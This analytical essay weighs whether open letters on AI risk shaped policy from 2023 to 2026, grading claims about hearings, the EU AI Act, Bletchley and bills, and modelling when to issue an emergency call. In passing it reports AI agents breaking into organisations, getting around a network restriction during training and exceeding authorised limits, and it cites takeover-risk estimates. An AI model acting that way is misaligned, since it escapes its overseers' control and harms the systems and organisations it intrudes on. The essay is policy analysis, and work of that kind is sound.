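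Most claims of success come from the organisers, who need to persuade donors and volunteers that letters work. Officials also have a motive to credit the letters, since a minister would probably rather say that a thousand scientists convinced her than that a company's chief executive did.

Process tracing is a way of testing a causal claim about a single case. The researcher lists each step between the cause and its supposed effect, then looks for the evidence each step would have left. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named two useful tests. A claim must pass a "hoop test" to survive, but passing proves little. For example, officials must have made their decision after the letter appeared. A "smoking gun" is evidence that would be very unlikely to exist unless the claim were true, such as an email in which a minister tells her staff to draft a bill because of a letter. Finding one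 nearly settles the matter, but failing to find one doesn't, because most such emails stay private.

For each case below, the evidence consists of timing, citations in official texts, and testimony from the people who made the decision, weighed against other causes that could explain the decision.

### Washington in 2023

On 16 May 2023, seven weeks after the pause letter became known, a Senate subcommittee questioned Sam Altman and one of the letter's signatories, Gary Marcus. Senators asked about the proposed moratorium, so they knew of the letter. But the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, said he would be very worried about "a flat stop sign". He had opened the hearing with a fake recording of his own voice reading a speech written by ChatGPT, which suggests that the products had alarmed him. He also quoted a warning about superhuman AI that Altman had published in 2015, so he did not need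 the letter to learn what developers feared.

In July the same subcommittee heard from Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei. The letter may have made Bengio and Russell more prominent in Washington, though the senators might well have chosen them anyway.

Four days before that hearing, seven companies voluntarily committed at the White House to measures including outside testing before release and work on watermarks for synthetic media. In October President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. FLI had requested similar measures in the pause letter, but many other people had proposed them too, and neither the commitments nor the order cited a letter. The White House had already published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released.

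The best-known testimony about the order comes from Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff. He told the Associated Press that the president had watched the latest *Mission: Impossible*, in which the villain is a rogue AI, and had found plenty more to worry about. Reed also said that faked images and cloned voices had impressed Biden. He may have told the film story because it was amusing, but it is still more direct evidence than anyone has produced for the letters. Better evidence may emerge after January 2030, when the public can begin requesting Biden's presidential records. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, less than fifteen months after Biden issued it.

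### Europe and Britain in 2023

The best official response to the pause letter came from members of the European Parliament. On 17 April 2023, twelve members working on technology law, including the two who led the negotiations on the AI Act, published their own letter. They wrote that they agreed with some of FLI's concerns but not with its more alarmist statements, and they promised rules in the Act for "very powerful" AI. They also asked Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to call a global summit.

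The members had cited the letter within three weeks and connected it to a specific law. However, the two lead negotiators had already circulated draft obligations for general-purpose AI in mid-March, about a week before the date on FLI's letter. National governments had included such systems in their own negotiating position the previous December. FLI had also lobbied for this change by ordinary means since 2021, so if it influenced the Act, it may have done so through that lobbying rather than the letter. At most, the letter probably strengthened rules that were already being drafted.

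Von der Leyen never called that summit, but in September 2023 she quoted the Center for AI Safety's extinction warning in full in her annual address to the Parliament. She told members that hundreds of AI experts and executives had written it, then proposed an international panel of scientists on AI. A cautious politician was saying something that would have sounded eccentric a year earlier, and she named the signatories as her reason. This is nearly conclusive evidence that they gave her political cover, though it does not show that she would have kept silent without them.

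British policy changed quickly that spring. On 29 March the government published a plan for light regulation with no new AI law. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, and the official account of the meeting mentioned existential threats. The extinction warning appeared six days later. The next day Sunak said the government was looking at it very carefully, and on 7 June he announced the summit held at Bletchley Park in November. In an October speech he said leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers warned of such risks.

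Sunak's testimony is therefore evidence that developers' warnings influenced him, but the developers had warned him in person before their one-sentence statement was published. He announced the summit eight days after the statement came out, and his staff would probably have needed longer than that to arrange it with Washington. The statement may have done more to help him defend the summit than to prompt it. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, then agreed at Bletchley that advanced AI could cause "catastrophic" harm, though they accepted no limits on building it.

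### The red lines deadline and the proposed ban

The organisers of the 2025 Red Lines call wanted governments to agree on enforceable prohibitions by the end of 2026. By early December there was no sign that they would. The closest step was *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which 22 political leaders released in September 2026. They suggested that an international institution might "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", which would fall short of a prohibition. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the leaders did not set the thresholds, create an agency or make anything binding.

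FLI's call for a prohibition on superintelligence has done a little better, because its central idea became a bill. On 3 September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill, which would permanently ban developing and deploying superintelligence. They defined superintelligence as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

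If Sanders and Casar had copied FLI's statement, their bill would probably resemble it more closely. FLI wanted to prohibit only systems that greatly outperform all humans, and only until scientists and the public were satisfied. The bill would also prohibit less capable systems, and it includes no such condition for ending the ban. Sanders and Casar may still have got the idea from FLI's campaign, which had publicized it for almost a year, but they could also have got it from Geoffrey Hinton, whom Sanders often quotes, or from the summer's incidents. No government has adopted such a ban.

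### From "Pacing the Frontier" to the leaders' call

The events of 2026 came so close together that their order matters more than usual.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the Hugging Face break-in |
| 23 July | Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act |
| 28 July | Employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| 3 September | Sponsors of state AI laws call for a pacing agreement |
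| 8 September | Jacob Coxon, who has resigned from Anthropic, warns that AI could kill everyone |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for an industry-wide slowdown |
| 16 September | Twenty organisations write to the Senate |
| 21 September | World leaders publish their call |
| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign a voluntary accord |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress |
| 5 November | METR reports that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed |
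| 9 November | Six states, ten companies and four civil society groups sign the Paris declaration |
| 30 November | Amodei announces a delay in training |
| 2 December | Sanders calls AI a national emergency |

The July letter's influence is easiest to see in the vocabulary of later statements. Five weeks after it appeared, the New York, Illinois and California legislators behind three state AI laws published *A JOINT STATEMENT OF STATE LEGISLATIVE SPONSORS OF FRONTIER AI SAFETY LAWS* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). It said that "coordinated initiatives to pace the frontier" were probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe, and asked the companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify. Nine days later Amodei titled an essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The legislators did not cite the letter, and they gave the incidents as their reason,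 calling them a "warning shot". But "pace" is an unusual word in this context, so they probably took it from the employees, directly or through the press.

World leaders made a weaker request than the legislators. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on the Finnish president's website, has signatories from twenty countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore. The signatories asked companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators enough access, and asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent from the launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

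The leaders said they were acting because AI systems had recently got around safeguards and broken into real systems, and because "leading scientists and executives" were warning about the pace of development. They named no letter, but they seem to have borrowed some language from this one. Both texts refer to "industry", government and "society" together, to emerging risks and to strengthening oversight. These phrases are common in policy documents, so the resemblance is suggestive at best.

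Amodei's essay, rather than the letters, could plausibly explain part of the leaders' text. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* notes that the leaders' request for evaluators followed his suggestion that companies give evaluators employee-like access. He had made that suggestion nine days earlier. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* describes model break-ins, then Coxon's warning, then the chief executives' appeals before the leaders acted. It also notes that the leaders did not directly propose a slowdown, the subject of the July letter.

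One letter, the "Call for Control", had a documented effect, though the leaders wrote it themselves. In November the signatories of the Paris declaration named it among the efforts that had "laid the groundwork" for their own. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), they promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository of non-sensitive results. France, which had not signed the Call at its launch in September, signed the declaration, as did OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Bengio for his nonprofit LawZero, and the heads of SaferAI and AI Safety Connect. People who usually wrote to governments were now signing with them, but the declaration contained much less than those people had asked for.

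### The White House accord and the bills in Congress

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. Thirteen days earlier, twenty organisations had asked the Senate for compulsory audits and binding standards. The overlap on audits is weak evidence that their request influenced the accord, because the chief executives had also proposed outside inspectors that month. The accord also falls short of the request because nobody can enforce it. Trump may have signed it to relieve pressure for a binding law, but nobody involved has said so.

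The AI Kill Switch Act came too early to be evidence that the 2026 letters changed policy. Representatives Lieu, a California Democrat, and Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it five days before "Pacing the Frontier" and two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) describes two main provisions. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the ability to slow or stop them, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it if a system could cause catastrophic harm.

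Lieu signed the extinction warning in May 2023, but he had already written in *The New York Times* that January that AI frightened him. His signature probably reflects a belief he already held, though an older letter might have influenced him.

The break-in explains the bill's timing better than its contents. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face attack, which began in a test. In late November, the bill was still in committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new members took their seats.

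In the Senate, John Kennedy of Louisiana tried to pass a separate "kill switch" bill by unanimous consent on 16 September, the day the twenty organisations sent their letter. Rand Paul objected that the bill might force doctors to build such switches into prescription software, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a committee to study superintelligence instead, but Kennedy refused because he thought that would waste time.

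The best candidate for an effect of the Senate letter is a change to a House bill. The FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would originally have stopped states from imposing several kinds of new obligations on developers. On 19 November Trahan outlined a version that would leave stricter state laws in force, as the organisations had wanted. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reports that she was also considering audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. But many Democrats already disliked overriding state laws, and by then they had won the House and needed Obernolte less. Trahan would probably have outlined much the same version without the letter.

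### Sanders's "national emergency"

On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency" and called for a pause on advanced systems and a ban on superintelligence. He planned to reintroduce his bill in January. He told senators, "I am not an expert. But I do listen to the experts," and explained at length whom he had listened to. According to Hindustan Times, he quoted Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of human extinction within a few decades, Bengio's remark that "we're playing with fire", and warnings from Amodei and Elon Musk.

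The newspaper's account mentions no open letter. All four men had signed at least one, but Sanders used their individual statements, which are more vivid than a text that a thousand people could agree to sign. He also listed recent disruptions to air travel and banking, and an OpenAI agent's intrusion into Australia's healthcare system. He cited polls and said that 46 of 47 communities had voted to limit or halt data centre construction.

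Amodei's announcement two days earlier gave Sanders a useful example, though some reports exaggerated it. Amodei had postponed one stage of one model, but Common Dreams (2026) wrote that Anthropic was "halting development of its most advanced AI models" because humans could lose control of them.

### The companies' pauses and delays

OpenAI had the most obvious reasons to slow down in 2026. In August it said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th. In late September it announced a wider pause for its most capable models. Press Trust of India traced the wider pause to an agent that got around a network restriction during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably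 stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters.

Each of OpenAI's decisions can therefore be explained by a recent technical or security failure. So can Anthropic's summer pause in some higher-risk training, which it disclosed a month after admitting that its models had broken into three organisations. The letters may have helped executives justify these pauses publicly, but no executive has said so.

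Anthropic's delay in November is the most interesting case because Amodei denied that any incident had caused it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that the company had postponed the pretraining of its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of data. He said Anthropic needed the time mainly to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment.

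Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic would also, for an experimental period, wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Amodei asked Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on all developers. Anthropic accepted a short wait on its own, but wanted a longer one only if its rivals had to wait too.

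The announcement came twelve days after the MisAnthropic Statement and followed three years of letters and OpenAI's delays. The critics may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic had planned to start pretraining in November, so it may have decided on the delay before the statement appeared. Amodei did not cite any letter in the passage about the delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), the first of his two reasons for wanting to slow down was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. He had also signed the July letter, and the same worry may have led him to sign it and, four months later, to delay the model.

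In a story WPXI carried as *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, the Associated Press wrote that watchdogs had for years urged the industry to slow down, and that pressure had grown in recent months because models appeared to evade instructions. This links the delay to outside pressure, but it is a journalist's judgement about the background, not evidence from inside the company.

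It is unclear how much Anthropic gave up. Outsiders cannot confirm that it would otherwise have started training in November. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* points out that the company had released new frontier models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, earlier that month. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16 per cent on the day of the announcement, though other news may have helped. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had objected in September that Amodei was proposing to slow a race his own company was winning.

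Only one company observed the six-week pause, which was also less than a quarter as long as the one FLI wanted in 2023. In his second essay Amodei still called stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable". If the letters influenced him, they did not persuade him to accept their organisers' larger demands.

### Letters, incidents, resignations and elections

Incidents explain more of the 2026 response than letters do. Campaigners had published several major letters since 2023, yet Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier AI. A detailed bill appeared within two days of the Hugging Face disclosure. State legislators and world leaders mentioned incidents but named no letters.

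Coxon's resignation seems to have attracted attention that the letters did not. WLRN attributes the pressure on lawmakers in September to his warning and to the chief executives' calls for a slowdown. Resigning means giving up a job, which may make it more convincing than a signature beside a thousand others. It also gives journalists a single person to interview. But the letters may have added to the effect of his warning, because many readers had already heard about the danger from better-known scientists.

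None of this persuaded Congress to act in September. Trump dismissed the warnings, and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said that nobody could rush AI legislation. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window for action before the elections was "essentially shut". In *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, Stanciuc (2026) reported that senators said much the same about the bills then proposed.

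The prospects for an AI safety law improved after 3 November, when Democrats won the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44. More than two dozen representatives from both parties launched an AI safety caucus. A Bloomberg story republished in The Business Times attributes the improvement to the Democratic victories and to public concern about security and the economy. The letters were the same before and after the election, so the new majority is the more likely cause.

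The polling cannot show whether voters were responding to warnings about AI. In one exit poll, 56 per cent said that AI and data centres were a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Because the question combined the two subjects, someone angry about a data centre's electricity use would have given the same answer as someone afraid of extinction. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures to restrict data centres, which few of the major letters had mentioned.

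Congress acted faster after a scandal at Nvidia than after any of these warnings. In early December, leaders of both houses agreed to add three bills restricting exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence act, which Congress has passed every year for decades. The bills had been in preparation for months, but Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, links the mood in Washington to the scandal. A year earlier, Nvidia had successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure. One of the bills would require closer tracking of chips abroad, similar to the verification that AI safety groups want, but lawmakers supported it to keep chips from China.

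### What experiments show about expert warnings

Experiments can provide the comparison group that historical cases lack, but they measure public opinion, not government decisions. The largest relevant literature is about climate change. In a 2024 study, Bojana Večkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues tested expert-consensus messages on 10,527 people in 27 countries. One group read that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. A second group also read that 88 per cent agree it is a crisis, and a control group read about something unrelated.

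The 97 per cent message corrected people's beliefs about what scientists think, with an effect of 0.47 standard deviations (d = 0.47). A randomly chosen person who read the message would give a higher estimate of the consensus than a randomly chosen person in the control group about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the message had no effect. The effects on people's own beliefs about climate change were much smaller, between 0.06 and 0.10, and the effect on worry was 0.05, too small to distinguish reliably from zero. The researchers found no direct effect on support for public action. Adding the word "crisis" made no difference.

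Aart van Stekelenburg and colleagues found a similar gap in an earlier meta-analysis of 43 experiments on contested scientific subjects. Consensus messages had an effect of 0.55 on what people thought scientists believed, but only 0.12 on what people themselves believed.

These results count against the idea that a list of experts can change public policy by changing people's minds. However, the samples in the 27-country study were not representative, and participants saw one short message about a subject most of them already knew. Attitudes to AI may be easier to change because they are newer, but AI experts disagree far more than climate scientists do. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome was 5 per cent, so an honest message could not claim a consensus close to 97 per cent.

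A consensus message can change behaviour when people have a way to act on it. In a study of about 2,100 people in the Czech Republic, Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues told some participants that 90 per cent of doctors trusted the Covid vaccines, when most people thought only about half did. Vaccination rose by about four percentage points, and the difference lasted for nine months. Those participants could protect themselves by making an appointment, but somebody who learns that scientists fear superintelligence has no comparable option.

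Few experiments have tested AI warnings directly. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich reported three, with a total of 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They showed people headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, about its present harms or about its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophic risks but did not reduce their concern about harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained greater. This is good evidence against the claim by critics of the 2023 letter that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms. It does not show whether such talk distracts legislators. Hoes and Gilardi also did not vary who had signed a warning, so they could not tell whether people find Hinton's name more persuasive than Altman's.

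Legislators respond to their own constituents. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole had voters call a randomly chosen group of Michigan's state legislators about an anti-bullying bill, and found that the calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. If that result applies to AI, a union's members could achieve more by calling their representatives than the union does by signing a letter.

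### Did public opinion move?

The public was cautious about AI before most of the letters appeared. In April 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed about 2,400 American adults and estimated that 51 per cent supported a pause in some AI research and 25 per cent opposed it. That July the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 72 per cent of voters preferred to slow AI down and 8 per cent preferred to speed it up. In 2025 Gallup surveyed about 3,100 Americans and found that 80 per cent wanted rules for AI safety even if the rules slowed AI development.

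The 51 and 80 per cent figures come from different questions, so they don't show a rise in support. A pause is a more drastic proposal than safety rules, and people are reluctant to oppose safety. A poll that repeats its wording is a better guide to the trend.

Pew Research Center has asked American adults about the growing use of AI since 2021, with samples of between about 5,000 and 11,000. The share who were more concerned than excited was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in December 2022. It rose to 52 per cent in August 2023, and was 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in 2025. FLI's pause letter and the extinction warning both appeared before the August 2023 survey, but so did GPT-4, and ChatGPT had spread rapidly by then. Far more people encountered these products than the letters. Pew's question also measures general concern, not support for slowing AI.

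By late 2026 demand for action was strong. Sanders cited a poll in which 81 per cent of Americans thought Congress was doing too little to regulate AI. Nobody has measured how much the letters contributed to that opinion, as opposed to the break-ins, fear of job losses and nearby data centres.

### Grading the claims

In the table below, "supported" means an official text or a decision-maker's own words show the effect. "Plausible" means the timing and content fit, but something else could explain the result equally well. "Unsupported" means the timing is wrong, the effect did not happen, or only the order of events suggests a connection.

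| Claimed effect | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The extinction warning helped politicians to speak openly about extinction | Supported | Von der Leyen quoted it in full and cited its signatories |
| The pause letter brought about the 2023 Senate hearings | Plausible | Senators discussed it, but ChatGPT had already alarmed them |
| The 2023 letters led to the White House commitments and executive order | Unsupported | Officials cited no letter and had begun work on AI policy earlier |
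| The pause letter strengthened the EU AI Act | Plausible | Twelve members of Parliament cited it, but draft rules for general-purpose AI already existed |
| The extinction warning led to the Bletchley summit | Plausible | Sunak cited developers' warnings, but had also heard them in private |
| The Red Lines call produced an international agreement | Unsupported | There was no sign of one by early December 2026 |
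| FLI's call for a prohibition inspired Sanders's bill | Plausible | The central demand matches, but the definition and conditions differ |
| "Pacing the Frontier" gave politicians and executives a new vocabulary | Supported | State legislators and Amodei used its distinctive phrase within seven weeks |
| "Pacing the Frontier" prompted the world leaders' call | Plausible | Some wording is similar, but the leaders named incidents first and cited no letter |
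| The world leaders' call contributed to the Paris declaration | Supported | The signatories in Paris cited it by name |
| The letters led to the White House accord | Unsupported | The twenty organisations had asked for binding rules, and executives had proposed outside inspectors themselves |
| The 2026 letters led to the AI Kill Switch Act | Unsupported | Lieu and Moran introduced it first |
| The Senate letter changed the FRONTIER Act | Plausible | Trahan's changes match two requests, but the election also explains them |
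| Open letters prompted Sanders's "national emergency" speech | Unsupported | In press accounts he cited individual experts, incidents and polls, but no letter |
| The letters caused OpenAI's pauses | Unsupported | Its own agents' failures explain them |
| The letters contributed to Anthropic's six-week delay | Plausible | Amodei had signed one and denied that an incident was the cause, but his own worry could explain both |
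| The letters raised public support for slowing AI | Unsupported | Concern rose in 2023 as ChatGPT spread, and no study isolates the letters' effect |

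## How do groups decide when to make an emergency call?

Officials in 2026 responded to incidents more than to letters, so the date of a letter may matter as much as its wording. A group that speaks too early may be wrong in public and lose credibility. If it waits for clear evidence, there may be no time left to act. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that clear evidence would never come.

### The fire alarm argument

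Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) opens with a 1968 psychology experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reacted 75 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. When three real students sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing, even after they began to cough. Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so each person acts calm while checking how the others react, and sees only people acting calm.

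A fire alarm solves this problem because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. This works even though an alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false.

Yudkowsky was answering people who thought AGI was too far away to work on and planned to start when it was closer. He gave five reasons not to wait:

- People may need to prepare early for a distant event. He borrowed an example from Stuart Russell. If astronomers learned that aliens would land in thirty years, people would start planning today.
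- Inventions can look decades away until just before they arrive. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, two years before he and his brother achieved it. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he produced one.
- The best-informed team determines when a technology arrives. Everyone else knows less than that team, so their own sense of what is missing is a poor guide.
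- Researchers judge difficulty by the tools they have now. Yudkowsky estimated that one graduate student could do in a week anything the whole field had been able to do with neural networks five years earlier.
- Most people who call AGI distant have no model of future progress. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of experts for the least impressive feat they were very confident AI could not manage within two years. There was a silence, and then two of them gave tentative answers.

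He also cited a survey of 352 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Respondents gave an even chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people within 121 years. When the question was about every task instead of every occupation, the estimate was 44 years. The two questions are so similar that the respondents can hardly have had firm views about the timing.

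Yudkowsky concluded that people would be able to dispute every sign of AGI until somebody had built it. He suggested that anyone who felt too uncertain to act should ask whether they would be ready to act if everyone on Earth shared their estimate and agreed on what to do about it. If so, they are worried more about other people's opinions than about the evidence.

His argument is a good reason to prepare early, but it gives little help in deciding when to declare an emergency. He accepted that people also said a technology was fifty years away when it really was. If nobody can tell the last two years before AGI from any earlier two years, a group had no more reason to raise the alarm in 2026 than in 2017. Anyone who makes an emergency call has to believe that some signs help predict timing.

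Grace replied in her 2021 essay *Beyond fire alarms*. She doubted that embarrassment explains as much as Yudkowsky thought, since a student who sees two calm people also has some evidence that the smoke is harmless. She argued that groups often start taking a danger seriously without an alarm, as evidence builds up and some people speak or act before the rest. Climate change is an example, though it shows that this can be slow.

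### Did an alarm ring in 2026?

*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an introductory explainer, distinguishes a fire alarm from a warning shot. An AI trying to break out of a laboratory would be a warning shot. A fire alarm would be an achievement that people had agreed beforehand to treat as a sign that AGI was close. People had proposed chess, Go, the Turing test and driving, among others, as fire alarms, but AI passed each one without most people concluding AGI was imminent.

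By this definition, the Hugging Face break-in was a warning shot. METR's November report on Anthropic was closer to a fire alarm, because many people changed their forecasts or spoke out within days of reading it. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar pace for months, and an exasperated Mowshowitz asked whether people had really needed to hear it from METR to believe it.

Yudkowsky's theory would explain the delay, since METR's report made it respectable to say what many people already suspected. Another explanation is that METR's agreement was real evidence, because METR, unlike the companies, does not benefit when investors think the companies' products are improving quickly. Either way, many well-informed people remained unconvinced, as Yudkowsky had predicted.

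### When is a call worth the risk of being wrong?

Suppose an emergency call does B units of good if the danger is near and C units of harm if it is not, and let p be the probability that the danger is near. On average, the call's net benefit is pB − (1 − p)C, which is positive when p is greater than C/(B + C). If B is 20 and C is 1, a group should make the call when it thinks the probability is above 1/21, or about 5 per cent.

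The gain, B, has to account for the chance that the call works. If averting a catastrophe is worth 2,000 and the call has a one in a hundred chance of averting it, B is 20. If the chance is one in a thousand, B is 2 and the threshold rises to 33 per cent. A group therefore cannot justify every call by pointing to the size of the catastrophe.

People also disagree about C, so two people who agree on how likely the danger is can still disagree about whether to raise the alarm. A campaigner may count only some lost credibility. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think drastic restrictions on AI would do harm, would count the damage from a policy that governments adopted unnecessarily. If C were 20 as well, the threshold would be 50 per cent.

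The rule compares calling now with never calling, but most groups could also call later. Suppose a group puts p at 10 per cent, so that calling now is worth 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1. Suppose also that a report due in three months will settle whether the danger is near. The group could wait for the report and call only if the danger is near. It would then avoid the risk of a false alarm, but its call would be worth less because people would have less time to respond.

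| Probability that the danger is near | Value of calling now | Value of waiting, if B falls to 15 | Value of waiting, if B falls to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 33 per cent | 6.0 | 5.0 | 3.3 |

If the chance of real danger is 10 per cent, the group should wait if the delay reduces the call's value by a quarter, but not if it reduces it by half. If the chance is one in three, the group should call now in both cases. The example also assumes that the report will settle the question. If the report would reveal a real danger only half the time, waiting would be worth 0.75 at a 10 per cent chance and a quarter reduction, which is less than calling now. If all the signs will stay arguable, as Yudkowsky argues, a group gains little by waiting for better ones.

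A group can estimate the harm of a delay by counting back from the date it expects the danger. If it expects the danger in twelve months and thinks governments need nine to respond, it has three months to persuade them, even if the evidence is still incomplete. After the July break-in, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #78* (2026) estimated that computer security strong enough to contain AI reliably would probably take years. A group that accepts that estimate and thinks the danger is a year away is too late to ask only for better security, and would have to ask for a slowdown.

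### What if other groups are deciding too?

Suppose ten groups separately judge whether the danger is near. If it is not, and each group has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. They recommend that a group consider why others with the same evidence have held back.

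That advice can also keep everyone silent, as in the smoky room, where each person takes the others' inaction as a reason to do nothing. Private discussion helps with both problems because groups can learn whether the others are unconvinced or only waiting for someone to join them.

A group can make its action depend on what others do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks people to pledge to march in Washington and promises that the march will happen only if 100,000 others pledge too. Nobody risks marching almost alone, and if the march happens it will be large. But a group cannot know when such a condition will be met, so it gives up control of the date.

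### What groups have said about their own timing

Groups usually explain their demands in detail but write much less about why they chose a particular moment, which outsiders often have to infer.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) justified the timing of its 2023 pause letter by citing OpenAI's remark about future limits. The letter came out eight days after GPT-4, which suggests that the model's release also influenced the timing. It is less clear why FLI chose October 2025 to launch its call for a prohibition. By then it had hundreds of prominent signatories and a poll, so it may simply have published when these were ready.

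In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute responded to the Hugging Face break-in with a newsletter titled *The most urgent warning shot yet*. The newsletter reports that Anthony Aguirre released a video shortly after the news broke. In it he set out the argument of his essay *Control Inversion*, that aligning AI with human values would not be enough to keep people in charge. He could respond quickly because he had already worked out this argument.

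The Center for AI Safety has explained the wording of its one-sentence statement more fully than its timing. Dan Hendrycks probably published it two months after the pause letter because the subject was in the news and that letter had left room for a simpler text. The share sale clearly determined the date of the November 2026 statement against Anthropic.

MIRI is unusual because its case does not depend on a trigger. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) said it aimed to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide "before it is too late", and argued that nothing less would prevent misaligned AI from destroying humanity. Harlan Stewart, of its communications team, explained that MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful about agreements between governments. MIRI has thought for years that the probability is already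 above the decision rule's threshold.

MIRI chooses dates for particular projects. In its review of 2024, it wrote that some of its work required "discretion or timing" and that it was not yet discussing at least one large project. That project was probably *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025.

PauseAI has also demanded a halt continuously since 2023, so it mainly has to decide when to call street protests. *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* (Shapira, 2026) reports that its British branch called a "March Against AI Extinction" in London for 21 November 2026. The march came sixteen days after METR's report and two days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Marches take time to prepare, so the organisers may well have picked the date before they knew about the report.

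### Why Christiano, Cotra and the AI Futures Project spoke in November

The people who raised the alarm in November 2026 explained their reasons more fully. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Paul Christiano (2026) saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. He admitted that no one could calculate the probability from a model or a comparable past event, but he felt that developing AI as fast and as easily as possible would make a takeover about as likely as not.

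Christiano had changed his mind in the previous two months because AI systems had become much better at research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and because METR had published its findings on Anthropic. In a podcast that Mowshowitz summarises in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk of losing control within a year closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent.

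Christiano also did not want to wait, because if a company built a very powerful system and only then held it back, somebody might steal it, and the company would be in a close race with a less careful thief. He thought companies should probably slow down now, until they had the security and oversight to stop later, when stopping would matter most.

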